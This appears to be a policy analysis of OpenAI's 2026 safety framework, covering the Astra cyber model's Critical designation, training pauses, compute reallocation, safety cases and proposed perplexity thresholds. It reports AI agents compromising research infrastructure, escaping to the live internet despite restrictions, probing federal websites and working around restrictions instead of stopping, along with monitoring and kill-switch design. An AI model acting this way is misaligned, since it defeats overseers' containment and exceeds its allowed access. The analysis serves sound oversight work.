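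| After the July incident | Pause RL for two weeks on the newest models meant for release | Improvised |
| 7 August | Strengthen Astra's safeguards before knowing whether it was Critical | Foreseen |
| 7 August | Stop only the Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Contrary to it on a strict reading |
| August | Hold back the largest planned RL run until the 28th | Foreseen in outline |
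| 18 August | Announce a revision of the framework | Foreseen, but late |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical and clear it for release | Foreseen, but under standards written in August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stop one training run, then pause work on the most capable models | Improvised |
| 28 September | Call for written safety documentation before any large RL run continues | Improvised |
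| 18 November | Publish safeguards for each stage from research to release | Improvised in most details |

### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to strengthen the research environments and test them for weaknesses by attacking them. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended.

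No capability threshold triggered any of this. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved in the incident, so the company must have rated the models that were involved as High at most. OpenAI had come close to describing the danger in its 2025 framework, which warned that a High model able to act on its own for long periods and get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misaligned models only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test in a research cluster doesn't clearly count as that.

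OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It concentrated on models its staff were using and on the most advanced RL runs, which OpenAI thought were the riskiest, and did not cover all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. This looks more like a gap in the plan than a breach of it, although outsiders can't check whether the research clusters met the framework's security standard for High models.

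In late May, staff noticed unauthorised communication that may have been an earlier warning. If it was part of the same problem, the company lost about seven weeks because nobody escalated it, and a better threshold wouldn't have helped.

The new monitoring covers all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. When the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is better than a rule that lets staff decide whether to raise the matter.

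### A model that might be Critical

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security for OpenAI's more capable models, monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and a pause in any Astra work that didn't yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

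Here OpenAI followed its framework closely. It had promised to start work on safeguards whenever a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It had done the same for biology in June 2025. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

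OpenAI continued some development of Astra, however. By 18 August, some training and testing met the new requirements and was going ahead. Many other projects were waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. A 2025 reader of the framework would probably have expected all development to stop, because OpenAI had set no safeguards for Critical models until that week.

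OpenAI has two possible defences, and both fit the wording of its promise to halt. The promise applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have. OpenAI also described the new controls the day it raised the alarm, so arguably it had already specified the safeguards and had no reason to wait. But the promise does very little to stop a company if the company can meet it by writing a list of controls.

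The hold on the largest RL run fits the framework better. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during development for any model it *forecast* would reach the Critical level. During the hold, staff trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather evidence about the models' behavior.

It's hard to say how large a jump Astra was. OpenAI described it as a significant increase over GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no earlier trend to compare it with. Astra got a perfect score on one test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so that test can't measure the full extent of its ability.

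### Where the computing power went

The August restrictions stopped much of the work on Astra, but most of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI reports that computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power beforehand. For every 1,000 chips in the RL work that OpenAI analysed, the change was roughly:

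| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

A restriction that removed more than half of Astra's chips reduced the total by about 2 per cent. The figures cover one week and only some of OpenAI's work. The starting point was also unusual, because most of Astra's RL computing power in the previous two and a half weeks had gone to testing the new safety and security measures.

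A lab can more easily keep a promise to pause if it can use the chips elsewhere. Suppose each chip is worth 80 per cent as much on another model as it was on Astra. If the lab takes 151 chips off Astra, moves 128 to the other model and leaves 23 idle, it loses about as much value as it would by leaving 49 idle. It therefore gains less by breaking its promise, so even a small penalty may be enough to make it comply.

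But a pause that requires little sacrifice is also weak evidence that a lab is careful, because a careless lab could accept one too. Moving chips to weaker models helps with the danger of what Astra itself might do, but much less with the danger that AI is improving faster than researchers can make it safe, because the lab can test ideas on other models during the pause and use them in Astra's successor afterwards.

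The July shutdown seems to have set OpenAI back more. It affected a service that many projects shared, and computing power for RL fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. A promise to pause therefore has more effect if it covers a whole activity, such as all training with tools, than if it covers one model. A lab could also commit in advance to a use for the freed chips, such as giving half of them to safety research. OpenAI hasn't promised that, but it wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how to use computing power freed by new controls.

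### Clearing Astra for release

On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement, it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had already restarted the large RL run on 28 August. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

The safeguards had improved a lot, by OpenAI's own measures. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also wrote a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model very hard tasks and let it attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

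The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about and had spent the summer improving how well its models follow security restrictions. It would have been alarming if Astra had failed. The result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation nobody had thought to test.

OpenAI had also written much of the standard that summer, while it was preparing the model for release. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it narrowed a security requirement eight days before the requirement took effect, although OpenAI was defining something it had left unspecified rather than loosening an existing rule. An outside body with access to the evidence could have checked whether the new standard was strict enough. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but the company didn't say in its announcement what part, if any, the committee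 played.

### The second pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI cleared Astra, an agent in a training run got onto the live internet despite the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It isn't clear whether this was the run OpenAI had restarted in August.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Only the first assumption clearly failed. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

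OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. The company announced this on 25 September, during the pause, and ended the pause on 1 October. It decided to abandon the original run and begin a new one with more alignment training. Customers could use existing products throughout.

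Writing down the assumptions helped, much as it does in discovery-driven planning, because staff knew which assumption had failed and what they had to show before they could start again. The framework had given them no such guidance. In it, OpenAI promised to check the information and review whether its safeguards were sufficient if they didn't work as expected, but didn't mention stopping anything in the meantime.

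No government ordered OpenAI's pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the labs to slow down, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, so concern for its reputation, as well as for safety, gave it reason to pause. It expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

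### Safety cases for training

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate cases of misalignment. OpenAI treats a full safety case, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

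The 2025 framework already required a written Safeguards Report, but mainly for models that OpenAI was about to deploy. Under the new guidelines, a large training run is itself a reason to write the argument down, whatever level the model has reached. This would have covered the models in the Hugging Face incident if they were in a frontier RL run, though perhaps not if they were only being tested. It also doesn't depend on anyone noticing in time that a model is close to a threshold.

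A safety case can still be wrong, as OpenAI had just found out. It is most useful if somebody tries to disprove each assumption before the run begins, preferably somebody who doesn't want the run to go ahead.

In November OpenAI described a fuller set of safeguards, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain other models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

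Several of these measures respond to specific failures from the summer. Training offline addresses the gap that let an agent reach the internet in September, and the 35-second stop addresses the reported failure of the kill switch. OpenAI was clearly learning, but mostly from accidents it had failed to prevent.

### Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks

Anthropic had no cyber threshold during the same months. It could still act on cyber risk, but it had not stated a level at which it would have to. Its earlier scaling policies had listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without requiring safeguards. Version 3.0 removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026, and none of the main changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4 restored them.

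The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI announced a pause a few days later, which surprised observers because Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious of the two.

But Anthropic's models were causing similar incidents. According to 北京商报, the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which models had got out of a test environment and reached real systems. It responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing the set-up of some RL training environments and pausing non-essential training. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal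 use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. By the end of November it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Both companies cut off internet access, moved people or computing power, and paused something, though only OpenAI had a threshold. This suggests that incidents would have forced many of OpenAI's changes even without its framework. The best evidence that the threshold mattered is that OpenAI restricted Astra before it had caused any known harm, while Anthropic's changes mostly came after something had gone wrong. The comparison would be stronger if we knew the two companies' models had been equally good at hacking.

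### Did the framework work?

Supporters of the framework can point to the speed of the August decision. OpenAI had decided in advance which test results would concern it, so nobody had to argue about whether Astra's were bad enough to justify new restrictions. It published the finding within a day and later accepted the Critical label. Anthropic had dropped its pause promise partly out of concern that such promises discourage labs from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI still made that admission, although the formal admission had few consequences for the company because it came in the same announcement as permission to release.

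OpenAI also didn't use its clause about careless rivals to lower its safeguards. It raised them, and describes the cost and delay to its research as "great".

Critics can reply that events overtook the framework in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the August announcement as an admission that the company's safety rulebook was out of date. OpenAI said more mildly that it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and go beyond it. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still promising that update eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it.

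The critics are right about July. The framework ranked models by what they could do, but OpenAI's trouble came from how loosely it had confined models it considered less dangerous. The incident, not a threshold, led to the two-week pause. It probably also made staff more willing to restrict Astra in August, so the framework was probably not the only reason for those restrictions.

OpenAI had left the most important instructions in its framework blank and had to write them while a valuable model was awaiting release. This was a larger problem than rewriting the plan after an accident, which isn't a failure in itself. OpenAI also explained most of its changes in public. The framework worked fairly well as a warning system, at least for Astra, but gave OpenAI little guidance on what to do next.

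OpenAI could have done more of this work earlier without predicting Astra. After it released its first High model in February, it could have drafted a standard for Critical models and tested it on one training run. Its engineers would have learned how long it took to move work into a more secure environment. Instead, they learned this in August, when part of the research programme had already stopped.

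### Thresholds for every lab

A lab that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so OpenAI began to argue for rules that would apply to all labs. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and offered to develop voluntary standards with other labs in the meantime. It also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published twelve days later, added common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents across countries.

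The most ambitious version was OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would move as safety research improved and people became more capable. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold in a series. The first check would be whether people could monitor the model well enough.

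OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Labs can calculate perplexity with little compute, and it tends to change smoothly, which makes it better for setting a series of thresholds than a test that models suddenly pass. To encourage others to use the measure, OpenAI has published how its own scores changed over time.

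But perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can do as an agent. RL can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting the next word, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were largely about RL. A lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more dangerous. Labs would also have to test models on the same text, keep it out of the training data, and allow for differences in how models divide text into pieces.

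*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open the first threshold and the evidence a lab would need to pass it. These are separate problems, because a score can show when a model needs closer examination without showing whether people can monitor it. The analysis also suggests that an agreement should name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*.

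That is too harsh for a first proposal, since a shared rule could get labs to add safeguards that none of them would add alone. But a lab will worry that the others are cheating unless somebody can check, and nobody can check yet because the proposal has no reviewer and no numbers.

The agreement would also have to deal with computing power. If all the labs stopped work on models above the threshold and moved their chips to models just below it, as OpenAI largely did in August, they could obey the rule while hardly slowing their total research. Such an agreement would be enough if the labs only wanted to keep the most dangerous models out of use until the safeguards were ready, but it would give safety researchers much less extra time than people would expect from a "pause".
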